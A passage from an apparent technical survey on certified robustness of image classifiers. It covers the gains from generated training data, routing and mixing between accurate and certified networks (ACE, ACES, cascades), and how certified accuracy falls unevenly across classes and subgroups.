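Hu and colleagues measured larger gains. When each batch contained three generated images for every real one, their enlarged network rose from 69.2% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.0% to 50.1% on CIFAR-100. Their headline improvement of up to 8.5 points instead compares their final network with an earlier one that already used generated images, so it combines the effects of architecture and data. They discarded the 20% of generated images that a separate classifier scored as least convincing. That classifier was pretrained on 940 million images, so some outside information entered the training set.

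Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify, so the network uses less of its capacity on outliers and ambiguous cases. The SortNet results suggest instead that generated images mainly reduce overfitting. If generated images helped only because they are easier, dropping the hardest real images should give a similar benefit, but neither group seems to have tried this.

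### How far the doubling rule extends

The doubling rule gives an optimistic estimate of how much data high certified accuracy would need. Going from 62% at 50,000 images to 90% would take 28 / 5 = 5.6 more doublings, or about 2.4 million images. Because the curve flattens, the actual number would be higher.

Generated images have raised certified accuracy by much less than the rule predicts. The next table compares the predicted and measured gains on CIFAR-10, in percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255.

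| Network | Generated images | Doublings of the data | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large, 600 epochs | 1 million | 4.4 | 22 | 4.5 |
| LOT, large, 600 epochs | 5 million | 6.7 | 33 | 4.7 |
| LOT, large, 600 epochs | 10 million | 7.7 | 38 | 4.6 |
| Enlarged LiResNet | 1 million | 4.4 | 22 | 8.9 |

The first million generated images gave a fifth to two-fifths of the predicted gain, and the next nine million gave no measurable gain. One likely reason is that a diffusion model trained on 50,000 photographs can only recombine what those photographs contain. Prach and Lampert suggest that the lower quality of generated images may also contribute. They saw the gains fade in their own 1-Lipschitz networks when they added data without enlarging the network. Their estimate for randomized smoothing, which doesn't restrict the network, kept improving.

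The training schedule is another reason. At 35,000 generated images per epoch, a run of 200 epochs draws 7 million images, so it can't show the network all 10 million. A run of 600 epochs draws 21 million, about two views of each image. Comparing 5 million with 10 million images in runs this short can't reveal much about the value of the larger set.

Adversarial training gives a sense of how much computation further gains would take. According to Brau and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train a network on 300 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. It reached 74% accuracy under attack, the highest for CIFAR-10 at the time. The scaling law they fitted levels off at about 90%, which would take around 10^30 operations to reach.

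Gaining those 16 points would take a billion times the computation, or roughly one doubling for each half point. The estimate assumes that training methods don't improve, and it is very uncertain because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude. It also covers only accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, so it gives no figure for certified networks. Still, it suggests that generating more images of the present kind is unlikely to close the remaining gap with a reasonable amount of computation.

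### What a larger network adds

The clearest evidence that model size can be the limit comes from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, 26 times as many as CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt at several sizes on 400 of its classes. The table gives the accuracy of the 32-layer networks in percent, with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Width | Parameters | Clean | Certified |
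|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each fourfold increase in parameters added 5 to 6 points of clean accuracy and 3 to 4 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of flattening. Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, then leveled off at 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

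Among networks with a billion parameters, the one with 32 layers had the highest certified accuracy, 30.0%, while the other shapes had 28.6% to 29.6%. These differences are too small to show which shape is best. The network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 had 26.8% certified accuracy in one experiment and 28.9% in the other, so some other training setting probably differed.

On CIFAR-10, data is the limit for the same architecture. When Hu and colleagues scaled it up further without generated images, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, a pattern known as robust overfitting. The published networks already show signs of this at larger radii. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10.

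| Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at radius 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 at 108/255. Adding generated images to the same network's training set then raised it by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. With these images, doubling the parameters improved certified accuracy at every radius and raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Data therefore limited these networks first, and model size limited them once the generated images were added.

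### Reading the training and test curves

Comparing certified accuracy on training and validation images is the best single way to tell whether data or model size is the limit. Both should be measured on unmodified images, because augmented training images are harder and hide overfitting. They should also be measured at the target radius and at a larger one, where a shortage of data tends to show earlier. Recording both throughout training also shows whether the network is still improving.

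| Certified accuracy on training images | Certified accuracy on validation images | Likely limit | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| low and still rising | rising with it | training time | more epochs |
| low and flat | close to the training figure | capacity or over-regularization | a weaker constraint in the loss, then a wider network |
| high | far lower, flat or falling | data | real or generated images |
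| high | far lower, but better in a larger network | both | images first, then a larger network and more epochs |

Prach and Lampert's network belongs in the third row, with certified accuracy of 93% on training images and 62% on test images. A network in the second row needs a check for over-regularization before anyone adds parameters, especially if it was trained on interval bounds. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the equivalent check is to lower the offset or temperature in the loss and see whether clean accuracy on the training images rises.

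Two short experiments can confirm the diagnosis:

1. **Halve the data.** Train on a random half of the images for twice as many epochs, so that the computation stays the same. The drop in validation accuracy estimates what the last doubling of the data was worth.
2. **Halve the width.** Train a narrower network on all the images. The drop estimates what the last increase in size was worth.

Suppose the full network certifies 60% of validation images, the same network trained on half the data certifies 55%, and a narrower one trained on all the data certifies 59%. Doubling the data then added 5 points and widening the network added only 1, so the budget is better spent on more images. If the gains were 1 and 5 points instead, it would be better spent on a wider network. Differences of less than a point need repeated runs to confirm.

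The gain from the last doubling of the training set is an upper estimate of the gain from generated images, which have helped much less than real ones would. A million generated images is a sensible starting point, because Altstidl and colleagues gained little from more. Adding them usually calls for retuning. In these experiments, it helped to train for more epochs and reduce regularization, for example by removing dropout. Without retuning, a disappointing result may come from the old settings rather than the images.

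## Routing inputs between an accurate model and a certified model

If more data and a larger network don't recover enough accuracy, a system can use an ordinary network for some inputs and a certified one for the others. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, introduced such a design, ACE, with three parts. The core network is an accurate classifier without certificates, and the certification network is a smaller classifier trained for provable robustness. The selector s returns 1 or 0 for each input x, and the system's label is

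s(x) · certification network's label + (1 − s(x)) · core network's label

so the certification network handles the inputs for which s(x) = 1. Users can plug in an existing core network without retraining it.

### What the proof has to cover

Altering an image can change which network the selector picks, as well as the label a network assigns. A certificate for the whole system must therefore cover every network that the selector could pick after an allowed change.

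If a verifier proves that the selector returns 1 for every allowed change to an image, the core network is never used. The certificate then requires only the usual proof that the certification network's label stays the same.

If the verifier proves that the selector always returns 0, the certificate needs a proof for the core network. The ETH Zurich group's published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, can attempt this proof, but the group recommends turning the attempt off in its instructions. Core networks are usually large and not trained for provability, so the proof is rarely feasible or successful. In practice, these images get a label without a certificate.

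If the verifier can't prove that all allowed changes to an image lead to the same network, a certificate requires a proof for each network, and both proofs must be for the same label. The proof for the core network usually fails, so these images rarely get a certificate either.

### Why an uncertified selector voids the guarantee

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades, which select a network without proving that the selection stays the same within the certified radius. A cascade runs several certified networks in a fixed order and returns the label and certificate of the first one that certifies the input. The selection therefore depends on whether each earlier network certifies the input, which can change within the radius.

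Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the radius is 1. Network A labels everything below 0 "cat" and everything above 0 "dog", so it can certify only inputs at least 1 away from 0. Network B labels every input "cat". At 0.5, A cannot certify its label, so the cascade uses B and returns "cat" with a certificate. A change of 0.7 moves the input to 1.2, where A certifies "dog" and the cascade returns that label. The cascade's certificate at 0.5 is therefore false, even though both networks' certificates are valid.

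The problem also occurs in real networks. Mangal and colleagues attacked cascades that other researchers had trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For up to 88% of the images with a correct label and a certificate, they found an allowed change that altered the label. In the worst case, a cascade's certificates covered 97% of the test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. A cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always below the certified accuracy of its best single network, so cascading often made the system less robust. They also describe a weighted vote among networks that gives valid certificates, but they leave training suitable networks to future work.

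A cascade-like selector can be made valid for a 1-Lipschitz network if it uses that network whenever the network's certified radius is at least a positive threshold t. Moving an input by a distance r shrinks the certified radius by at most r, so an input with a certified radius R stays on that network and keeps its label for every change shorter than R − t. With t = 0.05, an image with a radius of 0.25 keeps a certificate of 0.20, and no separate verifier is necessary. However, the threshold lowers certified accuracy. With t = 36/255, a composite built on BRONet-L would certify 57.2% of CIFAR-10 at 36/255 instead of 70.6%, since 57.2% is BRONet-L's certified accuracy at 72/255.

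### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented and describe 100 inputs. "Proved" means correct, with a proof for both the selector and the network.

| | Inputs | Correct | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the certification network | 40 | 34 | 28 |
| Sent to the core network | 60 | 57 | 0 |
| Composite | 100 | 91 | 28 |
| Certification network alone | 100 | 55 | 35 |

The composite has 36 points more clean accuracy than the certification network alone and 7 points less certified accuracy. The gain comes entirely from the 60 inputs sent to the core network, which labels 57 of them correctly, while the certification network would have labelled 21 correctly. The 7 lost certificates are for inputs that the selector sent to the core network or for which the proof for the selector failed.

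The composite is less robust than the certification network. If attacks can change every label the core network gives, the composite's robust accuracy is between 28% and 34%, compared with 35% to 55% for the certification network.

A selector is useful only if it beats random routing. Suppose the core network is 95% accurate and a system routes inputs by serial number, ignoring their content. To reach 28% certified accuracy, it must send 80% of the inputs to the certification network, and its clean accuracy is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 95 = 63%. The selector in the example therefore adds 28 points of clean accuracy over random routing. A perfect selector would send only the provable 35% of inputs to the certification network, for about 97% clean and 35% certified accuracy. Cascades are meant to achieve this, but a valid selector must give the same output for every allowed change to an input, so it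 can't separate the inputs that sharply.

### Results for interval-based certificates

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, ACE reached 90.1% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues describe this as the first result to combine such high clean accuracy with nontrivial certified accuracy.

Combining newer, better networks can now outperform ACE's published results. Randomly sending 43% of the images to one of De Palma's certified networks, and the rest to a pretrained network with 99% clean accuracy, would give about 91.6% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy. A trained selector between those two networks should do better, so ACE's design can probably achieve more now than its published results show.

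### The version for randomized smoothing

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended the design to randomized smoothing and called it ACES. Both the selector and the certification network vote over noisy copies of the image, while the core network runs once on the unaltered image. The certification procedure is as follows:

1. Run the usual smoothing procedure for both the selector and the certification network to get a lower bound on each majority's share of the votes. Each bound has a failure probability of 0.05%, for a total of at most 0.1%.
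2. If the selector's majority is for the certification network and both bounds exceed 50%, return that network's label with a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(smaller bound).
3. If the selector's majority is clearly for the core network, return the core network's label with a radius of 0.
4. If the selector's vote is too close to call, return the label on which both networks agree, again with a radius of 0. If they disagree, or the certification network's own vote is too close, abstain.

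With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 90% for the certification network, the radius is 0.64 if the selector's bound is 97%. If the selector's bound is 80%, the radius falls to 0.42, because a larger change to the image might route it to the core network.

The table shows results, in percent, on 500 ImageNet images. The core network is EfficientNet-B7, a large ordinary classifier, and the certification network is a ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.5. The selection threshold θ controls how many images go to the certification network. The last column shows the clean accuracy that random routing between the same two networks achieves at the same certified accuracy at radius 1.

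| θ | Sent to the certification network | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Clean, random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 |
| 0.1 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 65.9 |
| 0.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 61.2 |
| 0.3 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 59.1 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 57.2 |

At θ = 0.1, the composite keeps two-thirds of the certificates at radius 1, and its clean accuracy is only 3.4 points below the core network's. It is 14 points more accurate than random routing, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Some certificates are lost because the selector's output must also be proven constant. At that threshold, the selector sends 45.0% of the images to the certification network, but its output is provably constant up to radius 1 for only 31.8%.

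Composites are most useful at large radii, where the noise needed for certification makes a single smoothed network inaccurate. In one comparison by Horváth and colleagues, the most accurate smoothed network has 63.6% clean accuracy and certifies nothing at radius 2. An ACES composite whose certification network uses σ = 1 has 66.8% clean accuracy and certifies 22.6% at that radius.

As with ACE, better components have since mattered more than the selector. Carlini and colleagues' denoising classifier (77.1% clean, 54.3% certified at radius 1) beats the ACES composite at θ = 0.2 on both measures. Randomly routing inputs between that classifier and BEiT would give about 82.6% clean accuracy at 28.2% certified accuracy, compared with 80.0% clean accuracy for ACES at θ = 0.1. The newer components were trained on more images, so this comparison doesn't show that the ACES selector is poor.

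### What a composite does for a single image

At every radius in the table, the composite's certified accuracy is no higher than that of the certification network alone, because all its certificates come from that network. Its gains in clean accuracy come from images that the core network labels without a certificate.

Overall accuracy still improves because the certification network mislabels many images, and sending those to the core network loses no useful certificate. The system chooses a different compromise for each image, so it can go beyond the Pareto front of single networks.

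Attackers can still target the images without certificates, including by changing which network an image is routed to. The published ACE code computes two approximate lower bounds on a composite's accuracy under PGD, and eth-sri notes that both usually underestimate it by a notable amount. These bounds aren't comparable with a single network's accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

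### Training the selector and setting the threshold

Müller and colleagues proposed two kinds of selector. One is a separate network trained to predict which images the certification network can certify. The other uses the entropy of the certification network's class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Horváth and colleagues scale this entropy to run from 0 to 1. Suppose there are ten classes, and the network gives its top class 97% for one image and 90% for another, spreading the rest evenly. The entropy is about 0.09 for the first image and 0.24 for the second, so with a threshold of θ = 0.1, only the first would go to the certification network.

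The ACE instructions recommend training the core and certification networks first. A separate selector then starts from a copy of the certification network's weights, and a user can retrain only its last layer. For an entropy selector, the certification network is trained further with an added entropy term, typically weighted 0.5. Both kinds of selector need provable training because their output must be certifiable.

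According to Horváth and colleagues, a separate selector network works much better with deterministic certificates, but the entropy selector is better with smoothing. The entropy selector also takes little compute to tune, since a system can store each network's results once and then compute the composite's accuracy for any threshold. Certifying and labelling 500 ImageNet images for more than 100 thresholds took 23.8 hours on one graphics card, or nearly three minutes per image.

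The threshold trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy, so the earlier formula for the expected harm from mistakes applies. If mistakes with and without an attack are equally harmful, ACE's published network has lower expected harm than both the ordinary CNN7 and the most accurate SABR network when about 4% to 18% of inputs are attacked. A more accurate ordinary network would narrow or eliminate that range.

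The composite adds little computation to randomized smoothing, because it needs only one pass through a large core network on top of thousands of noisy passes. An entropy selector reuses the certification network's outputs, whereas a separate selector needs its own noisy passes. With deterministic networks, inference usually takes a few passes in total, but each certificate also needs bounds on the selector. Horváth and colleagues used 100,000 votes even to measure clean accuracy. A system that uses fewer votes may abstain more often on images near the threshold, so its clean accuracy should be measured again with that number of votes.

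### Mixing the outputs instead of choosing

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run an accurate and a robust network on every input and average their class probabilities:

(1 − α) · accurate network's probabilities + α · robust network's probabilities

The certificate assumes nothing about the accurate network. In the worst case, an attack makes it give 100% to a wrong class and 0% to the right one, which lowers the right class's lead by 1 − α. Suppose the robust network provably keeps the right class ahead of every other by at least m throughout the radius. It then contributes at least α · m to the lead, so the mixed label can't change if

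m ≥ (1 − α) / α

At α = 0.8 the robust network needs a lead of 0.25, and at α = 0.6 it needs 0.67. A lead can't exceed 1, so no certificate is possible below α = 0.5. The method averages probabilities instead of raw scores because raw scores have no upper limit, which would let an attacked accurate network outweigh any lead.

To turn this condition into a radius, let L be the Lipschitz constant of each class probability in the robust network, and let m₀ be its lead on the unaltered image. A change of length r reduces the lead by at most 2Lr, so the certified radius is

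(m₀ − (1 − α) / α) / (2L)

For a smoothed robust network, L is about 0.8/σ, but the smoothing proof gives a larger radius than the general formula. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, mixing at α = 0.8 reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.48, because the vote has to stay above 62.5% to 37.5%. The general formula gives only 0.17.

Mixing therefore works like routing with a soft threshold. The accurate network can change the label only where the robust network lacks a wide lead. Proving that the lead stays wide certifies both the label and the choice between networks, so there is no separate selector to certify. Mixing makes the same tradeoff between accuracy and certification as ACE, and it has to run both networks on every input.

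Bai and colleagues also let α vary with the input, using a mixing network that learns to detect attacks. On CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this version reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, though neither figure is a certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than that of any model then listed on RobustBench. An attacker can try to lower α, and the mixing network has been shown to withstand only the kinds of attack it saw in training. Setting a minimum for α restores the certificate, with the minimum replacing α in the formula.

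If the sets of images reachable by allowed changes never overlap between classes, some mixing weight α(x) makes the mixture correct whenever either network is. But the proof sets α(x) according to whether the accurate network is right, which a real system can't know, and it doesn't show that training can find such a function.

*MixedNUTS* (2024) replaces the mixing network with a nonlinear function applied to the robust network's scores, with settings chosen by grid search. The function barely changes the robust network's own accuracy but makes its confidence more useful for mixing. On CIFAR-100, this gave 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% accuracy under attack, 2.1 points lower and 3.1 points higher, respectively, than with the mixing network.

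*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) applies fixed mixing, with α of at least 0.5, to networks in which a router combines several smaller "expert" networks. Its certificate adapts the Lipschitz formula above. The certified radius depends mainly on the experts' Lipschitz constants, so it shrinks when the experts are complex.

### Routing between certified models

A router can also choose between models that all provide certificates. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* justifies using a separate noise level for each image by proving that a smoothing certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant within the certified region, even if it varies elsewhere. A smoothed router selects the noise level and certifies that its choice stays the same up to one radius, and the smoothed classifier certifies its label up to another. The final radius is the smaller of the two,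 and the failure probabilities add. The router's noise is at least as strong as any level it can select, so the limit that finite sampling places on the router's radius doesn't reduce the largest possible final radius.

To train the router, Sun, Mao and Vechev use 100 votes to estimate each training image's certified radius at every candidate noise level, then use the best level as the label. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy is higher than that of earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input, with relative gains of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. Inference takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. The same router can also select from ready-made smoothed classifiers. Unlike ACE, this design can pick a different branch for an image without giving up its certificate.

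*CertMoE* (2026) uses a similar two-step proof for mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router activates a few of many sub-networks (experts) for each input. The method first proves that the router's choices stay within a larger pool of experts, since requiring it to always activate exactly the same ones would be too strict. It then certifies the output of the network restricted to that pool and combines the radii from the two steps. A larger pool makes the routing easier to certify but leaves more combinations of experts for the output proof to cover.

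## Checking how the cost falls on classes and subgroups

The accuracies reported so far are averages over whole test sets. Two certified networks can lose the same amount of clean accuracy on average but lose it on very different images. A user who cares most about one kind of image, such as pedestrians or malignant tumours, needs to know the accuracies on those images.

### How the average can rise while the worst class falls

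The figures in this table are invented percentages for two certified networks and an ordinary one on four classes with 1,000 test images each.

| Class | Ordinary, clean | Network A, clean / certified | Network B, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 96 | 88 / 66 | 92 / 76 |
| Ship | 95 | 87 / 64 | 90 / 72 |
| Dog | 88 | 70 / 46 | 70 / 46 |
| Cat | 85 | 63 / 36 | 56 / 28 |
| Average | 91 | 77 / 53 | 77 / 55.5 |

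On average, certified networks A and B both lose 14 points of clean accuracy relative to the ordinary network, and B's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than A's. On cats, however, B's certified accuracy is 8 points lower than A's, and B loses 29 points of clean accuracy, compared with 22 for A. On cars, B loses 4 points of clean accuracy, compared with 8 for A.

Real networks show the same pattern. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise of σ = 0.5. The first trained on noisy images, and the second also trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.12, the second had slightly higher certified accuracy on average (59.6% against 59.4%) but lower certified accuracy on its worst class (26% against 36%). At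 a radius of 0.5, its average was again higher (45.4% against 41.4%) and its worst class again lower (12% against 14%). The test used only 50 images per class, so a difference of 2 points is one image, and even the 10-point difference could be chance.

### What to report, and on how many images

A useful report covers the ordinary reference network and the certified network on the same test images:

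1. For each class and subgroup, give clean and certified accuracy, with the same radius and verifier time limit throughout.
2. Subtract each clean accuracy from the reference network's figure for the same group.
3. Name the worst group for clean accuracy and for certified accuracy. It can change from one network to the next, so comparing "cat" with "cat" isn't enough.
4. Add attack accuracy per group. If it holds up while certified accuracy drops, the group has lost proofs rather than robustness.

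A subgroup can be any set of images a user can identify, such as those taken at night or by one type of camera. The test set needs labels showing which images belong to the subgroup.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) proposes summary measures for such reports, including the gap between the best and worst class and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all classes are equal. In the invented example, the gap in certified accuracy is 30 points for A and 48 for B, and the Gini coefficient is 0.13 for A and 0.19 for B. Both measures also improve when the best class gets worse, so the worst class's accuracy is more useful.

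Small samples make equally robust classes look different. If ten classes all had a true certified accuracy of 50%, with 50 test images per class, the lowest would typically score about 39% and the highest about 61%. With 1,000 per class, as in CIFAR-10's test set, the lowest would score about 48%. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so which class scores worst depends largely on chance. It's safer there to pick the weakest tenth of the classes on one set of images and measure their average certified accuracy on another.

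For a group of 50 images, the 95% margin of error near 50% accuracy is about 14 points. Comparing two networks image by image gives a more precise estimate of their difference than treating their results as independent samples. If, out of 1,000 cat images, network A certifies 110 that B doesn't and B certifies 30 that A doesn't, the 8-point difference has a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 2.1 for independent samples.

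### Why similar classes lose more

Classes that lie close together have little room for a margin. Suppose three classes lie on a line, each normally distributed around its centre with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres are at 0, 2 and 8. With boundaries halfway between the centres, clean accuracy is 84%, 84% and 99.9%. Requiring a certified radius of 0.5 gives a certified accuracy about 15 percentage points lower than clean accuracy in each of the first two classes, and 0.5 points lower in the third.

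Clean accuracy falls in the same way if certified training makes a network drop fragile features. If this halves the distances between the centres and leaves the spread unchanged, clean accuracy falls by 15 points in the first class, 22 in the second, which has neighbours on both sides, and 7 in the third.

Certified robustness also depends on how much classes resemble each other. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, trained a small MNIST network with Wong and Kolter's bounds at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. For 10.08% of the fours, the bounds could not rule out a perturbation that would turn them into nines, compared with 0.26% of the ones.

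### How smoothing shrinks compact classes

Randomized smoothing is another cause of uneven accuracy loss across classes, because enough noise can eliminate the region of images in which a class wins the vote. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* shows that a region's shape affects how fast it shrinks as the noise increases.

If a class's region is a ball of radius R, the image at its centre keeps the most votes, so no image in the ball can be certified once the centre loses its majority. In d dimensions, Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, so about half of the noisy copies leave the ball when σ = R/√d. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, a ball of radius 10 loses its majority at σ = 0.18. The paper's general bound is slightly looser and guarantees that, with c classes, a ball-shaped region has vanished once σ exceeds R√(c/d).

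Regions that extend forever in some directions shrink too, unless their border is flat. For example, if a class occupies a right-angled corner in two dimensions, only a quarter of the noisy copies of an input at the tip fall inside it. The smoothed border therefore moves inwards to where half of them do, 0.54σ from each side. If ten perpendicular sides meet at the corner, the distance is 1.5σ. The paper proves that for cone-shaped regions the distance the border moves is proportional to σ. The neighbouring classes gain the space that the corner loses.

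The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, using figures from the same paper. Each cell gives the lowest and highest per-class accuracy on unmodified images, in percent.

| Noise σ | Trained with noise | Gap | Trained without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | – | – | 78 / 96 |
| 0.12 | 67.8 / 93.4 | 25.6 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 / 89.2 | 33.8 | 0 / 72 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 / 81.9 | 39.5 | 0 / 98 |
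| 1.00 | 20.8 / 72.8 | 52.0 | – |

From the ordinary network to σ = 1, the lowest class accuracy falls by 57 points and the highest by 23. In one set of networks, "cat" had the lowest accuracy at both ends of the σ range, with 67% at σ = 0.12 and 22% at σ = 1. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), which discusses the same results, calls this a serious fairness problem that must be solved before smoothing can be fully used in practice.

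The geometric argument fits the last column best. Without noise in training, more than three-quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy at σ = 0.5 and one class had 98%, so the network gave almost every noisy image the same label. Training with noise enlarges the regions. Every 32 × 32 colour image fits inside a ball of radius 27.7, and a class whose region stayed inside that ball could have no certified images above σ = 0.5. But Cohen and colleagues' network certified 34% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, so the regions of noise-trained networks must extend far beyond real images, and the theorems don't determine how much each class shrinks.

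Noise in training can also favour one class over another. In an example adapted from a constructed dataset in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, half of the points belong to class A and lie at 0.01 on a line. The other half belong to class B, with 80% of them at 0 and 20% at 1. An ordinary classifier can separate the classes perfectly. With noise of σ = 0.25, the points at 0 and 0.01 become almost indistinguishable, and more of them belong to A, so the best classifier labels everything from well below 0 up to about 0.52 as A. Class A keeps 100% accuracy and class B drops to 20%, even though the two classes are equally common.

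Training on 10 noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the lowest class accuracy at σ = 1 from 22% to 28%, but using 50 copies lowered it to 3%. All these networks were trained directly on noisy images, so the results may not hold for newer classifiers that remove the noise first.

### What adversarial training showed, and the thin record for certified training

Researchers first documented large class gaps in adversarially trained networks. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reported that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network mislabelled about 7% of the images in each class, give or take 5 points. After adversarial training, the clean error averaged 15.5%, but it was 32.8% for cats and 6.1% for cars. Under attack, the error averaged 56.4%, with 82.4% for cats and 34.3% for cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that ordinary networks have class gaps even when each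 class has the same number of training images, and that adversarial training tends to widen them.

More recent models follow the same pattern. Among 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, Shah and colleagues found that "cat" was the least robust class in 13 and "automobile" the most robust in 10. Models with higher average robustness tended to have larger gaps between classes. Shah and colleagues suggest that weakness comes from the class itself rather than from the training.

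These results can't be carried over to certified training. Interval-based training loses far more clean accuracy than adversarial training, and a class could lose accuracy because its images are hard to bound rather than because attacks succeed on them. There seem to be few published per-class figures for deterministic certified training, and the clearest are the baselines from Zhang and Evans's comparison.

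| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Class | Images not certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | digit 0 | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | digit 8 | 22.28% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | all digits | 13.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | truck | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | dog | 57.2% |

With about 1,000 images per class, these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. But the networks are from 2018, and the CIFAR-10 network mislabels 31.8% of clean images. Zhang and Evans give no per-class results for an ordinary network, so these figures don't show how much certification added to each gap. Per-class results for IBP-trained and 1-Lipschitz networks still have to be measured on the network in question.

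Results for subgroups are even scarcer. The closest is a study of skin lesions in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A smoothed network classified 82.9% of the images correctly but recognized only 15.0% of the malignant lesions. Another smoothing method had 83.1% accuracy but recognized only 0.8% of the malignant lesions. By the paper's counts, about 16% of the dataset's images are malignant. If the test images have the same mix, a program that always answered "benign" would be right about 84% of the time, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether a network can recognize malignant lesions.

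The study also lacks a usable baseline from a standard classifier. It reports that a standard classifier recognized 39.3% of malignant lesions and that only 3.4% of its "malignant" labels were correct. With malignant lesions making up 16% of the images, the classifier would have had to label more images "malignant" than there are. The two figures may have been swapped.

### Training on unequal costs

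If some mistakes are worse than others, training can concentrate on them. Zhang and Evans use a cost matrix, a table whose entry C(j, k) is the harm done when an attacker turns an image of class j into one that the network labels k. For an image of class j, their training loss adds this term to the ordinary loss:

α · log(1 + Σ over k of C(j, k) · exp(−J(j, k)))

Here J(j, k) is a proved lower bound on the gap between the scores of j and k, and α sets the weight of robustness. Suppose the bound is 0.5 for one class and 0 for another. If both mistakes cost 1, the first gap gets 23% of the gradient and the second gets 38%. If mistaking an input for the first class costs 10 instead, the first gap gets 75% and the second gets 12%, so training mainly widens the gap to the class with the costlier mistake.

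On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, protecting only dogs cut the share of dogs without a certificate from 57.2% to 28.9%, and protecting only trucks cut the share of trucks without one from 35.6% to 15.4%. Clean error over all classes also fell slightly, from 31.80% to 30.69% with dogs protected and 31.55% with trucks protected. The other nine classes probably lost certified robustness, because the loss doesn't require it for unprotected classes, but the published tables give certified results only for the protected class.

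Xin and colleagues extended the idea to smoothing by changing the certificate as well. Their radius uses the largest vote share among the labels that would be serious mistakes, instead of the runner-up's share. If σ = 0.5 and the votes are 70% cat, 25% dog and 2% truck, the ordinary radius is 0.30, but the label can't become "truck" within a radius of 0.64. This guarantee is weaker, so the results aren't comparable with ordinary certified accuracy. At radius 0.5, the same noise-trained network certified 22.3% of cats against any other label and 50.4% against "dog" alone.

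#### Reweighting and class-dependent radii

The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss on one class by a weight. Reweighting a noise-trained network raised certified accuracy on cats from 22.3% to 50.6% at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, and lowered overall clean accuracy from 65.4% to 64.2%. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, protecting one class raised its certified accuracy from 64.6% to 73.3% but lowered overall accuracy from 80.3% to 74.6%.

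Xin and colleagues' own method, Margin-CS, sets a higher target radius for the protected class than for the others. A penalty widens the margin of any correctly labelled image whose estimated radius is below its class's target. With cats protected, Margin-CS certified 54.8% of them with 67.5% overall accuracy, avoiding the loss of accuracy caused by reweighting. The gain for cats depends on the weight of the penalty.

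| Penalty weight | Overall clean accuracy | Cats certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 22% |
| 3 | 67% | 51% |
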